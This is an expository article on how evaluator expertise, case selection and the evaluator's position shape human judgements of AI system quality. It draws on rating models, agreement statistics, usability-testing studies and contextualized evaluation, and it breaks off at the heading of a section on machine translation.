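# How evaluator expertise and case selection shape judgements of AI system quality

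## What goes into a judgement of quality

Human evaluation means having people judge an AI system's outputs. Developers and researchers use it when no automatic check can determine whether an output is good, as with a translation, a short story, a research report or a suggested diagnosis. Typically, several people read outputs from two or more systems and either score them or choose between them, and the organisers combine the results into a ranking.

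A quality ranking of AI systems depends on the systems, who judged them and which examples the judges saw. Specialists and general readers can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. A single group of specialists can also reverse its ranking if the organisers replace routine examples with awkward ones. Neither result is necessarily a mistake, since people with different knowledge notice different things and systems have different strengths.

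### The parts of an evaluation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into elements, five of which matter most when people do the judging. The system is the thing being tested. Its version, settings and tools can all affect the output, so its name alone does not identify it. A case is one test item given to the system, such as a question, a patient record or a text to translate. The evaluator is the person who judges the output, whom many papers call a rater, grader, reader or annotator. A language model can also be the evaluator, and is then called an "LLM judge". The criterion is the aspect of quality being judged, such as accuracy or fluency. The rating is what the evaluator records, such as a score from 1 to 5.

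Carro and colleagues reserve "annotator" for someone who labels the test set before the system runs, for instance by writing down the correct answers. Separating annotators from the people who judge outputs is useful because expertise can enter at either stage. A layperson with a cardiologist's answer key can judge whether an output matches the cardiologist's answers, but without the key has to judge it from their own knowledge.

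The criterion is the easiest part of a judgement to overlook. If a form lists only "overall quality", a doctor may score the safety of the advice while a patient scores its clarity, and their scores are then recorded together even though they measure different things.

### Kinds of expertise

The word "expert" covers several kinds of knowledge. A domain expert knows the subject of the output, as a cardiologist knows heart disease. A task expert is skilled at the kind of work the system does. For example, a professional translator can spot a mistranslated clause in a cardiology paper without knowing how to treat heart disease. An AI expert knows how the systems work and where they tend to fail. An evaluation expert is practised at applying a scoring guide consistently across many outputs. One person may have any combination of these kinds of expertise, and each needs to be measured separately.

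Published labels such as "domain expert" often leave unclear what kind of expertise an evaluator has. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a study of software that writes literature surveys, used three "domain experts" whose research experience was in language agents, natural language processing and related areas of AI. They judged surveys on 30 topics, including nine outside computer science, where they knew about AI and survey writing but not necessarily the subject. The organisers did not ask them to verify every technical claim. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 "AI experts", who qualified through doctoral work or industry experience in the field, rated how far AI could automate various work tasks. They were judging what AI can do, and checking whether a finished tax return is correct would take a different kind of expert. On crowdworking platforms, which pay people for small online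 jobs, "expert" can mean only that a worker passed a qualification test, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPHERE*.

Domain expertise also comes in degrees. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes near-experts, who know the general field of a question, from deep-experts, who know its exact subject.

The case for giving domain experts the last word is conditional. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that expertise becomes reliable when a field has real regularities and gives practitioners the feedback they need to learn them. Medical diagnosis and legal reasoning may meet both conditions, but long-range political prediction does not, and expertise there tends to be unreliable. Arguably, the feedback must also concern the criterion being judged. For example, a radiologist may later learn whether a tumour was there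 but never learn whether the patient understood the report.

A layperson is the better judge of some criteria. Ma and colleagues distinguish domain experts from a system's intended users, and they warn that experts can be more reliable judges and still not see what users see. In one of their examples, teachers evaluated a tutoring system meant for students. Teachers can tell whether an explanation is correct, but confused students know best whether they can follow it.

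Readers of published evaluations often cannot tell which kind of expertise the evaluators had. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to go through 2,667 annotation tasks in natural language processing papers, some for building datasets and some for evaluating systems. The papers gave some information about the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but about their training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%.

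### Complexity, difficulty and representativeness

Calling a case "hard" conflates its complexity with its difficulty. Complexity is structural and depends on how many interacting parts, ambiguities or gaps the case has. Difficulty is how often people or systems fail on it. Representativeness applies to a whole set of cases and depends on how closely their mix matches what users will bring to the system.

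Researchers can sometimes measure complexity by counting. *SPHINX* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, increased quantities such as the number of shapes in an image or the size of a grid, and every model's accuracy fell. But it had to leave out tasks such as symmetry detection, whose complexity depended too much on the form and arrangement of the shapes to fit a single scale. Most cases that human evaluators see, such as patient records or legal questions, are probably more like symmetry detection in this respect.

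How difficult a task is depends on who attempts it. *DARE* (2026), a study of software repair, measures a task's difficulty by how often AI agents fail at it. It treats the result as a fact about how those agents fared, not as a fixed property of the task, so another population may fail on different tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets agents long tasks on a computer. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of those that would take a person less than thirty minutes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of test questions from language models' answers. According to *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement of this work, the difficulty labels that question writers gave to a set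 of science questions had only a weak relation to difficulty for the 22 models. The models may find different things hard than people do, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

A case can be difficult without being complex. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes "clerical" difficulty, where an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a bare number. A case with many parts can also be routine for someone who has seen many like it.

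Organisers often give up representativeness on purpose. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, selected 100 programming tasks because current leading models found them difficult. This is a sensible way to tell strong systems apart, but it samples a programmer's ordinary work poorly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that an average over test tasks can misstate the performance an organisation experiences if its work is concentrated in a few of them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined 25 widely used benchmarks and found that ten departed strongly from an even spread of difficulties. They defend the even spread only as a default for someone who knows nothing about the intended use, so a clinic that mostly sees colds should want an uneven one.

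### The rating model

A simple statistical model connects these parts. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + system + evaluator + case + system×evaluator + system×case + evaluator×case + residual

The overall mean is the average of all the ratings, and every other term measures how far ratings depart from what the simpler terms predict. The system term is high for a system that does well across evaluators and cases. The evaluator term measures severity and is negative for a harsh evaluator and positive for a lenient one. The case term is negative for a case on which all the systems score badly.

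The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. System×evaluator is one evaluator's liking or dislike for one system, beyond the evaluator's general leniency and the system's general quality. System×case is a system's particular strength or weakness on a case. Evaluator×case is an evaluator's particular leniency or harshness on a case, as when a cardiologist marks down every answer about heart disease, whichever system wrote it. The residual is whatever is left, including lapses of attention.

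Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, pair terms like these with plain questions. Whether some graders are stricter than others is a question about the evaluator term, and whether an LLM judge favours its own output is a question about system×evaluator. Radiology has a similar equation, with imaging tests in place of AI systems, and its reader studies supply the methods for estimating the terms from data. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, include a further term for the interaction of all three factors, system×evaluator×case. Researchers can separate this term from random error only if the same doctor reads the same image twice, which is uncommon because of the cost, so the sum above includes it in the residual.

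Now suppose that every evaluator judges every system on every case. Take one evaluator and one case, and subtract the rating of system B from the rating of system A. The overall mean is in both ratings, so it drops out. The evaluator term, the case term and the evaluator×case term drop out as well, because each is the same number whichever system produced the output. This remains:

A − B = difference in system terms + difference in system×evaluator terms + difference in system×case terms + difference in residuals

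Evaluators can differ widely in severity, but these differences cancel out of a comparison between two systems when every evaluator rates both. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI responses in a mental-health safety test. On a five-point scale, the most lenient gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. If the most lenient had rated only system A and the strictest only system B, the difference in severity alone would have given A an advantage of about half a point.

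That holds for severity in the strict sense of a constant shift on every output. The study attributes the gap to conflicting clinical standards, and if the strict psychiatrist objects to a fault that is more common in one system's outputs, part of the gap is a system×evaluator interaction and still affects the comparison between systems. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) separates the two effects in a tutorial with simulated data, where three language models score 120 pieces of writing by learners of English. A model's severity moves all its scores up or down, which matters for a pass mark. Interactions between model and response change the order of the responses, and in the simulation they account for 9.5% of the variance, against 4.8% for severity.

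ExpertCrowd-SWE provides a real example of system×case, and its mostly automatic grading largely removes the influence of human evaluators. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. A test drawn heavily from either group would have produced a clear winner. Even a system with a large overall lead can do much worse on a single case. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run of one task about cancelling jobs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, almost 35 points behind it overall, averaged 75.6% on that task.

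Averaging over many evaluators and cases reduces interactions that arise by chance, but not those that a whole group shares, such as a difference between experts and laypeople.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Systems A and B answer the same questions, some simple and some complex, and both experts and lay evaluators score every answer from 1 to 5.

| Evaluators and cases (invented data) | System A | System B | A − B |
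|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, simple cases | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Experts, complex cases | 2.6 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Lay evaluators, simple cases | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Lay evaluators, complex cases | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 |

If 90% of the cases are simple, the experts' average is 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 4.04 for A and 3.94 for B, so experts prefer A. If half the cases are simple, A averages 3.4 and B 3.7, and experts prefer B, even though their ratings of individual answers haven't changed. If p is the share of simple cases, A's average minus B's among experts is 0.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = p − 0.8, so experts prefer A only when more than 80% of the cases are simple. Among lay evaluators the difference is 0.4 + 0.1p, which is positive for any mix, so they always prefer A.

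The largest differences in the table are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. With all eight scores weighted equally, lay evaluators' scores are 0.625 points higher than experts', and scores on simple cases are 0.625 points higher than on complex ones. A leads B by 0.075 points.

The example also contains a pattern that the two-way interactions cannot fully reproduce. Moving from simple to complex cases shifts the experts' preference by a full point and the lay evaluators' by a tenth of a point, so the effect depends on system, evaluator and case together. It is visible here because each figure is a mean, but in a single rating it would be indistinguishable from noise.

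Sun and colleagues prove a general result about such reversals. The ranking on a test must match the ranking under the intended mix of cases if the gap between the systems under the intended mix exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the distance between the two mixes multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. The rate is steep for the invented experts. Moving ten percentage points of cases from simple to complex reduces A's lead by 0.1 points among them, compared with 0.01 among the lay evaluators.

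None of this settles which group is right. System A may write fluently but make errors on complex cases that only an expert would catch, or the experts may be marking it down for ignoring a professional convention that makes no difference to anyone who uses the answer. A hospital worried about such errors should look at what the experts found on complex cases, while a company that wants to know which system the public will like should look at the lay scores and can mostly ignore the experts' opinion.

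### Choices, odds and agreement

Evaluators often choose between outputs instead of scoring them. In a blinded pairwise comparison, an evaluator sees two outputs for the same case, with their sources hidden, and picks the better one. If evaluators pick system A's output in 60 of 100 comparisons, A has a win rate of 60%. Blinding keeps a system's reputation from influencing the judgement, although an evaluator familiar with its style may still guess which system it is. Carro and colleagues add that the order of the outputs can sway both people and LLM judges, so organisers should vary which comes first.

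In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator's severity and the difficulty of the case apply equally to both outputs, so they cancel out without any calculation. Interactions between the system and the evaluator or case remain. Pairwise choices also lose information, because a tiny advantage counts as much as an enormous one, and a 60% win rate does not show whether either output was fit to use. The choices may not even produce a consistent ranking, because a grader can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Dubois and colleagues note.

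Researchers often use an odds ratio to compare preferences between groups. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If lay evaluators choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons (odds of 3) and experts in 60 of 100 (odds of 1.5), the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups favour A equally, so any other value points to a system×evaluator interaction. The ratio is easy to misread, because lay evaluators in this example choose A 1.25 times as often as experts, not twice as often. Models of scores on short scales also use odds, such as the one in *Rating the Raters* (2026), in which a more severe evaluator is less likely to find features of hate speech in a comment.

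Kappa measures inter-rater agreement, that is, how often evaluators of the same items give the same judgement, with a correction for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula for Cohen's version, which applies to two evaluators:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 80% of outputs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa, but James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted.

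Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people code papers by hand, the coders agreed 79.2% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that makes this correction, was only 0.585.

Kappa also depends on the choice of cases. Suppose two evaluators each call 90% of outputs acceptable because most cases are easy. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 86% yields a kappa of only 0.22. James calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. An evaluation full of routine cases can therefore make competent evaluators look unreliable.

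High agreement does not prove that a judgement is correct. Kishore built a bias towards longer answers into the simulated language models' scores, and their combined scores still agreed with the simulated human scores by every conventional standard. Kishore found the bias only by comparing the gap between the two sets of scores with the length of the answers.

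## Usability testing and the idea that judgement is situated

Usability researchers were measuring disagreement between evaluators well before people began ranking chatbots. In a usability test, people try to do ordinary tasks with a website or software, often while saying their thoughts aloud. An evaluator watches and lists the problems they run into. This is more open-ended than scoring an answer from 1 to 5, because the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a problem.

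### The evaluator effect

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, asked four evaluators to analyse the same four videotaped test sessions independently. Between them, the evaluators listed 93 problems, of which only 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% appeared on just one. Because everyone had watched the same sessions, the differences must have come from the evaluators. The term "evaluator effect" refers to these differences in the problems people report when they use the same method on the same material.

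The evaluators also disagreed about which problems were most severe. Each picked the top ten from the full set of 93, and no problem made all four lists. Eleven problems made more than one list, but four of those had each been spotted on the tapes by only one or two evaluators. An evaluator chosen at random would have had at least an even chance of missing each of the four. Agreement was better for severe problems overall. According to a second account of the study, *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), all four evaluators found 41% of them, and 22% were found by only one evaluator.

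Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three common methods. One is the thinking-aloud test described above. The other two need no test users. In a heuristic evaluation, the evaluator checks an interface against a list of design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. This disagreement appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, for both cosmetic and severe problems, and for both simple and complex systems.

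Experienced evaluators still differed in the problems they reported in a later, larger test. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave 19 experienced usability professionals recordings of five people using a website. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. In both groups, the average professional reported about a third of the problems found by the group as a whole. When several professionals reported the same problem, they often disagreed about its importance. At least one rated it "critical" and another "minor" for 24% of such problems in the moderated sessions and 30% in the unmoderated ones.

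### Any-two agreement

The usual measure of the evaluator effect is any-two agreement, which compares two evaluators' lists:

any-two agreement = problems both evaluators found / problems at least one of them found

Researchers can measure agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number of different problems they found in total. They do this for every pair of evaluators and take the average. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues give an example in *Is What You See What You Get?*, from a study in which four researchers watched 16 recordings of people looking for a flight on an airline's website. One researcher found 14 problems and another found 17, with 10 in common. Together they found 14 + 17 − 10 = 21 different problems, so their agreement was 10/21, or 48%. The average over all six pairs was 41%.

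Kappa does not suit data from usability tests. Lewis and Sauro explain in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* that kappa needs a fixed set of items for both evaluators to classify, including items that both reject. In a usability test, nobody lists the things that are not problems, so the number of items both reject is always zero.

Any-two agreement cannot reach 100% when the two lists differ in length. Another pair in the airline study found 14 and 26 problems. If the longer list had contained everything on the shorter one, their agreement would still have been only 14/26, or 54%. They shared eight problems, so their agreement was 25%. A low figure can therefore mean that two people noticed different things, or that one of them reported more.

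Any-two agreement is also easy to confuse with the share of a group's problems that one evaluator finds. The "third" in the 2014 study is such a share. It depends heavily on group size, since the evaluator in a group of one always finds 100% of the group's problems. Any-two agreement in the same study was about 30%, according to Sauro, Atkins and colleagues.

Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 figures for any-two agreement, the share of two evaluators' combined findings that both reported. They ranged from 4% to 75%, with a median of 27%. The lowest came from an exercise in which four teams, working under few common rules, tested a calendar program. They reported 162 problems, only one of which all four teams found. Agreement is higher when evaluators watch the same sessions, but Sauro and colleagues report an average of only 48% across 11 such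 results.

All these figures depend on someone deciding whether two differently worded complaints describe the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the problems they had found, individually and in teams. Ten experts in human-computer interaction matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and similar whoever did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that researchers should not assume a correct matching exists.

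### What expertise changes

Novices and experienced evaluators both disagree among themselves, but expertise still makes a large difference, as Nielsen (1992) shows in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*. Three groups inspected a printed dialogue between a bank's automated telephone service and a customer trying to move $1,000 between accounts. The customer keys in the accounts and the amount, in cents, and only then hears that they do not have access to the transfer function.

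The dialogue had 16 known problems. The 31 computer science students with no training in interface design found an average of 22% of them each, and the 19 usability specialists found 41%. Another 14 specialists, who also had experience with telephone interfaces, found 60%. This last group's advantage varied greatly from problem to problem, as four of the problems show.

| Problem in the telephone dialogue | Students | Usability specialists | Specialists who knew telephone interfaces |
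|---|---|---|---|
| The error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| The error message is imprecise | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| The menu gives the number before the option | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| The system does not read numbers one digit at a time | 6% | 47% | 79% |

Knowing about telephones was a great help in spotting the problem with the menu, which said "three for transfers" instead of "for transfers, press three". The order hardly matters on a screen, but a listener has to remember the number while waiting to find out what it does. Five problems of this sort accounted for much of the gap between the two groups of specialists. Telephone knowledge was no help in spotting an imprecise error message. Nielsen attributes the gap to the telephone specialists' experience with this kind of interface, and says they were not necessarily better at usability in general.

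Evaluators with more expertise found more problems, but their lists still differed. Capra (2006), in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, gives an any-two agreement of 33% for Nielsen's 19 usability specialists. Nielsen himself had originally missed six of the 16 problems in the answer key, and added them after reading what the other evaluators had written.

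Combining evaluators' lists helped every group find more of the problems. Five students together found 51% of the problems, three to five usability specialists found 74% to 87%, and two or three telephone specialists found 81% to 90%.

### Disagreement as error

The more familiar of two explanations for such results is that an interface has a fixed set of problems, and evaluators report different ones because each misses some and reports others that aren't real.

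Capra develops this view by comparing usability evaluation with medical diagnosis. A doctor forms a hypothesis early and then looks for evidence that bears on it, which is efficient but can lead to known biases. Usability evaluators may likewise more readily notice the kinds of problem they have seen recently, or treat a tentative explanation as final. In Capra's study, 44 practitioners and graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording of people using a film database. Any-two agreement among the practitioners was 37%. In a simulation, adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems found by 34%, roughly as expected if individuals often overlook visible problems.

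Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute much of the disagreement between evaluators to vague instructions. Evaluators without a clear account of the system's goals choose different tasks to examine, and without a definition of a usability problem they can report almost anything as one. In the airline study, for example, the organisers deliberately asked only for "issues and problems". After merging duplicates they had 61 items, and they discarded 23 as suggestions or observations. One evaluator had reported being unsure why the site "recommended" certain flights, although none of the users had mentioned it. If the organisers had kept the discarded items, agreement would have fallen from 41% to about 36%.

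Fatigue may contribute too. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, inspect screenshots of two apps. It identified 73% and 77% of the known usability problems, compared with 57% and 63% for five experienced practitioners combined. The practitioners' performance declined as they worked through the tasks, while the model's held steady. However, the model was poor at detecting problems that only become apparent across several screens.

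Clearer criteria, better training and more evaluators help, but a good deal of disagreement remains. Hertzum and Jacobsen found a substantial evaluator effect even among people using cognitive walkthrough, which has a strict procedure.

### Disagreement as a difference in position

An error is a departure from a right answer, but the question "what is wrong with this interface?" may not have just one. Cockton opens *Usability Evaluation* with the proposition that usability is an inherent, measurable property of a system, but warns that things are not so simple. In the airline study, one evaluator complained that an offer of travel insurance took up the space where passengers would look for their flight details. Sauro and colleagues suspected that the airline had put it there on purpose, because insurance is profitable. If so, the design was working as the airline intended, even though it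 was a flaw for passengers.

The second way to understand disagreement starts from cases like this. On this view, a judgement is situated, meaning that someone makes it from a particular position, for a purpose and in a setting, and nobody can fully understand it without knowing all three. Most of the argument comes from four pieces of work, none of them about rating AI outputs.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had built in a plan for each copying job, and the system treated whatever it detected as a step in that plan. But it could detect only a few actions, such as a button press or an opened cover, and missed the users' talk, hesitation and attempts to work out what had gone wrong. As a result, an instruction that was correct according to the plan could still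 baffle the people reading it. Suchman argued that plans are resources people draw on as they act, and cannot settle in advance what someone will do in actual circumstances. The same is arguably true of a scoring guide, which helps an evaluator to judge but still takes interpretation to apply to a particular output. This would explain why strict procedures reduce the evaluator effect without eliminating it.

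Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, made a broader claim about objectivity in her essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She attacked the idea of an observer who sees everything from nowhere in particular, calling it a "god trick". In her view, all observation, including observation through instruments, is made from a particular position and takes in only part of the scene. She did not abandon objectivity, but argued that observers become more objective by making clear where they are looking from and taking responsibility for what they claim to see.

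The philosopher Sandra Harding reached a related position, which she called strong objectivity. The usual checks in science are good at exposing one researcher's bias, because others will fail to reproduce the result, but much worse at exposing an assumption that a whole research community shares. Harding proposed examining the researchers' own assumptions as critically as the evidence, and beginning from the lives of people whom the community has left out. Like the usual checks, averaging the ratings of a panel of only doctors leaves their shared blind spots in place.

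Steve Harrison, Deborah Tatar and Phoebe Sengers brought such ideas together in their 2007 paper on human-computer interaction, *The Three Paradigms of HCI*. The first paradigm treats a person and a machine as two parts that must fit together, and focuses on reducing errors. The second treats both as processors of information, and focuses on how efficiently information passes between them. In the third, using a computer means making sense of it in a particular setting, so the same system can mean different things to different people. Evaluators who produce different lists seem unreliable under the first two paradigms, but under the third, the difference may be a finding about the system.

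### Asking evaluators where they stand

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) applies this thinking to AI. Developers train language models partly on the judgements of crowd workers, and usually treat those workers as interchangeable. Arzberger and colleagues wanted to record the workers' positionality, meaning the social position and experience that shape how a person interprets something. Some datasets already list each worker's age, gender or nationality, but not which of these, if any, mattered to a given judgement.

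In one study, 30 crowd workers aged 19 to 67 judged a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product, both designed to have obvious fairness issues. The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of each text. Finally, they highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with any parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and gave a short reason. The task took 32 minutes on average. Five of the workers also gave hour-long interviews.

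The explanations revealed differences that ratings alone would have hidden. One woman, unhappy with her skin, wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good, while another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. The effect of a worker's position also varied. One black woman tagged her gender when objecting to the job advertisement and her ethnicity when objecting to the beauty advertisement, so a single demographic label would have predicted her reasons poorly.

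Reflection could also change a judgement. One worker had called the job advertisement "very fair", but when she went back to it she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude fluent bilingual people. This looks more like someone catching an oversight than a difference in perspective.

Not all the reflections were informative. One worker's whole explanation was the word "Women". Another criticised the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender. Reflection was also a lot to ask of workers paid £9 an hour, because some found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to acknowledge their advantages.

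The study shows that crowd workers can connect their judgements to their lives, but it cannot show that the judgements improved, because no comparison group rated the texts without reflecting. Workers who have just spent several minutes writing about their ethnicity and gender may also be more likely to give these as reasons, whether or not they influenced the original rating.

### Domain and experiential experts

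The idea that position affects what a person can see also suggests a broader notion of expertise. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) distinguish domain experts from experiential experts, who are living through a situation or are close to someone who is. A patient on dialysis, for example, is an experiential expert on kidney disease.

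Kahn and Kohli's main example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who should receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Specialists in privacy and development worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify individuals from the data. People in rural villages worried about what would happen if their spouse, household or neighbours saw the data. Kahn and Kohli do not say either group was right and the other wrong. Even a competent privacy review would have missed the villagers' concerns if it had consulted only the specialists.

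Experiential experts can contribute only if the questions suit what they know. The researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contained, and asked villagers how they would feel if particular people saw the records. Villagers had plenty to say about that. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they might have concluded that laypeople have no useful views on data privacy.

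### Telling evaluators who is asking

Finding people with the right experience is slow, and a quicker option is to describe the intended user to whoever is judging. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on questions like "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on who is asking. An answer that focuses on antioxidants might satisfy most people but be unacceptable for someone with high blood pressure. An evaluator who sees only the question has to guess who is asking, and two evaluators may guess differently.

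Questions that need more context are common. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, and three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. Language models then generated follow-up questions for each query, with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". A set of these answers described an imaginary user.

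The experiment compared three conditions. In the standard one, neither the systems nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it. In the third, both did. For each of three pairs of systems, crowd workers compared answers to 100 queries in every condition, with three people judging each comparison. Language models also judged answers to the full set of queries. The results for one pair, with each verdict decided by majority vote, were as follows.

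| Who saw the context | Evaluators | GPT-4o preferred | Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | People | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Evaluators only | People | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Systems and evaluators | People | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Nobody | LLM judges | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Evaluators only | LLM judges | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Systems and evaluators | LLM judges | 68% | 32% | 0% |

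Among human judges, the ranking reversed only when the systems had also seen the context and written new answers. When people were told about the user but the answers stayed the same, their preference between these two systems barely changed. The reversal may therefore be due more to one system tailoring its answers better than to how people judge. LLM judges, however, did change their verdict on identical answers, and the lead also switched in the other two pairs, although one had started almost level. The human figures come from fewer than 100 queries each. Gemini's initial lead works out at 40 queries to 33, which could easily be chance.

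Malaviya and colleagues found that evaluators agreed somewhat more often when they had context. Among people, the share of judgements that matched the majority rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. All six were significant among LLM judges. Human agreement without context was low, at between 66% and 71%, given that a two-to-one split among three evaluators counts as 67%. Evaluators who had the context also gave more reasons about content and fewer about style, length or tone.

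Some of this improvement may have come from a change in procedure. People who saw the context had to check both answers against every follow-up item before giving an overall preference, while the others gave theirs without this step. Using a checklist might make people more consistent and more attentive to content, regardless of the items on it.

The project also examined which users the systems' answers suited when nobody described the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, rated GPT-4o's default answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts. If that rating is right, domain experts who judge such answers by their own needs will mark them down as too simple, even when the answers are at the right level for most of the people who ask.

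### Is every verdict equally good?

An evaluator's position can influence which question they ask and what they are equipped to notice, but it does not make their answer true, so careless evaluators cannot defend a bad judgement by calling it their perspective. Haraway anticipated this defence and rejected relativism along with the view from nowhere. Treating all positions as equally good also avoids responsibility, because nobody then has to explain what their position allows them to see and what it hides.

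Evaluators sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong about the facts. In Capra's study, one user could not find a search box at the bottom of an actor's page, and four evaluators recommended adding a shortcut to it higher up, although the page already had one. A difference in perspective cannot justify the claim that the shortcut was missing, since anyone can check the page. The mistake is still evidence about the interface, because a link that usability evaluators overlook is probably too easy to overlook. Only three of the 44 evaluators pointed out that the link existed and was badly designed.

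Other disagreements disappear once the evaluators know what they are supposed to be judging. If one evaluator assumes that the coffee question comes from a healthy adult and another assumes it comes from someone with high blood pressure, both may be right about the user they have in mind, and telling them who is asking resolves the disagreement.

Neither of these remedies would resolve the dispute over the insurance offer. An evaluator working for passengers and one working for the airline could agree on where the offer appears, how many people it confuses and how much money it makes, and still disagree about whether it is a problem. They want different things from the page, and further observation will not settle whose aims should take priority.

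The claim that position explains a disagreement can also be tested. If it is true, people who share a position should notice similar things, and their advantage over others should be greatest where their experience is relevant. Nielsen's telephone specialists fit this well. They did far better than other specialists on problems peculiar to telephones, but no better on an imprecise error message. The 33% agreement among the 19 usability specialists fits badly, since they had similar expertise and still produced very different lists. Suchman's idea of a situation arguably includes passing circumstances, such as where someone happened to be looking, but if "position" covers every momentary distraction, it no longer explains much. A better check would be to have the same people evaluate the same material again some weeks later, to see whether the differences between them persist, which would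 suggest different perspectives, or change, which would suggest lapses. Reader studies in radiology have more formal methods for working out how much disagreement comes from the evaluators and how much from the cases.

A harder objection is that whoever sorts perspectives from mistakes also judges from a particular position. The researchers in the airline study discarded 23 items as not really usability problems, but acknowledged that a design team would probably want to hear about at least one of them. Harding would scrutinise the sorting as well. Organisers can publish what they discarded and why, and can use existing standard forms to record the backgrounds of the people who made the decision. Readers with different priorities can then sort the items again, although the original sorters will still have some influence.

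Product teams can merge different evaluators' lists of usability problems, so the practical objection that they need a decision rather than a collection of perspectives is weak here. Sauro argues that agreement may not even be the goal, since testing is meant to improve the product and varied evaluators find more to fix. Merging also accumulates false alarms, but a team can check those one by one.

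Unlike lists of usability problems, conflicting rankings of AI systems cannot simply be merged. If experts prefer system A and lay users prefer system B, no single ranking can reflect both preferences, and an average depends on how many of each group the organisers recruited. Kahn and Kohli compare the choice of evaluators to designing an aeroplane, where structural engineers judge whether it can withstand the loads and passengers judge whether it is comfortable. Averaging those judgements would make no sense because they assess different things.

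## Machine translation and the 2018 finding of human parity

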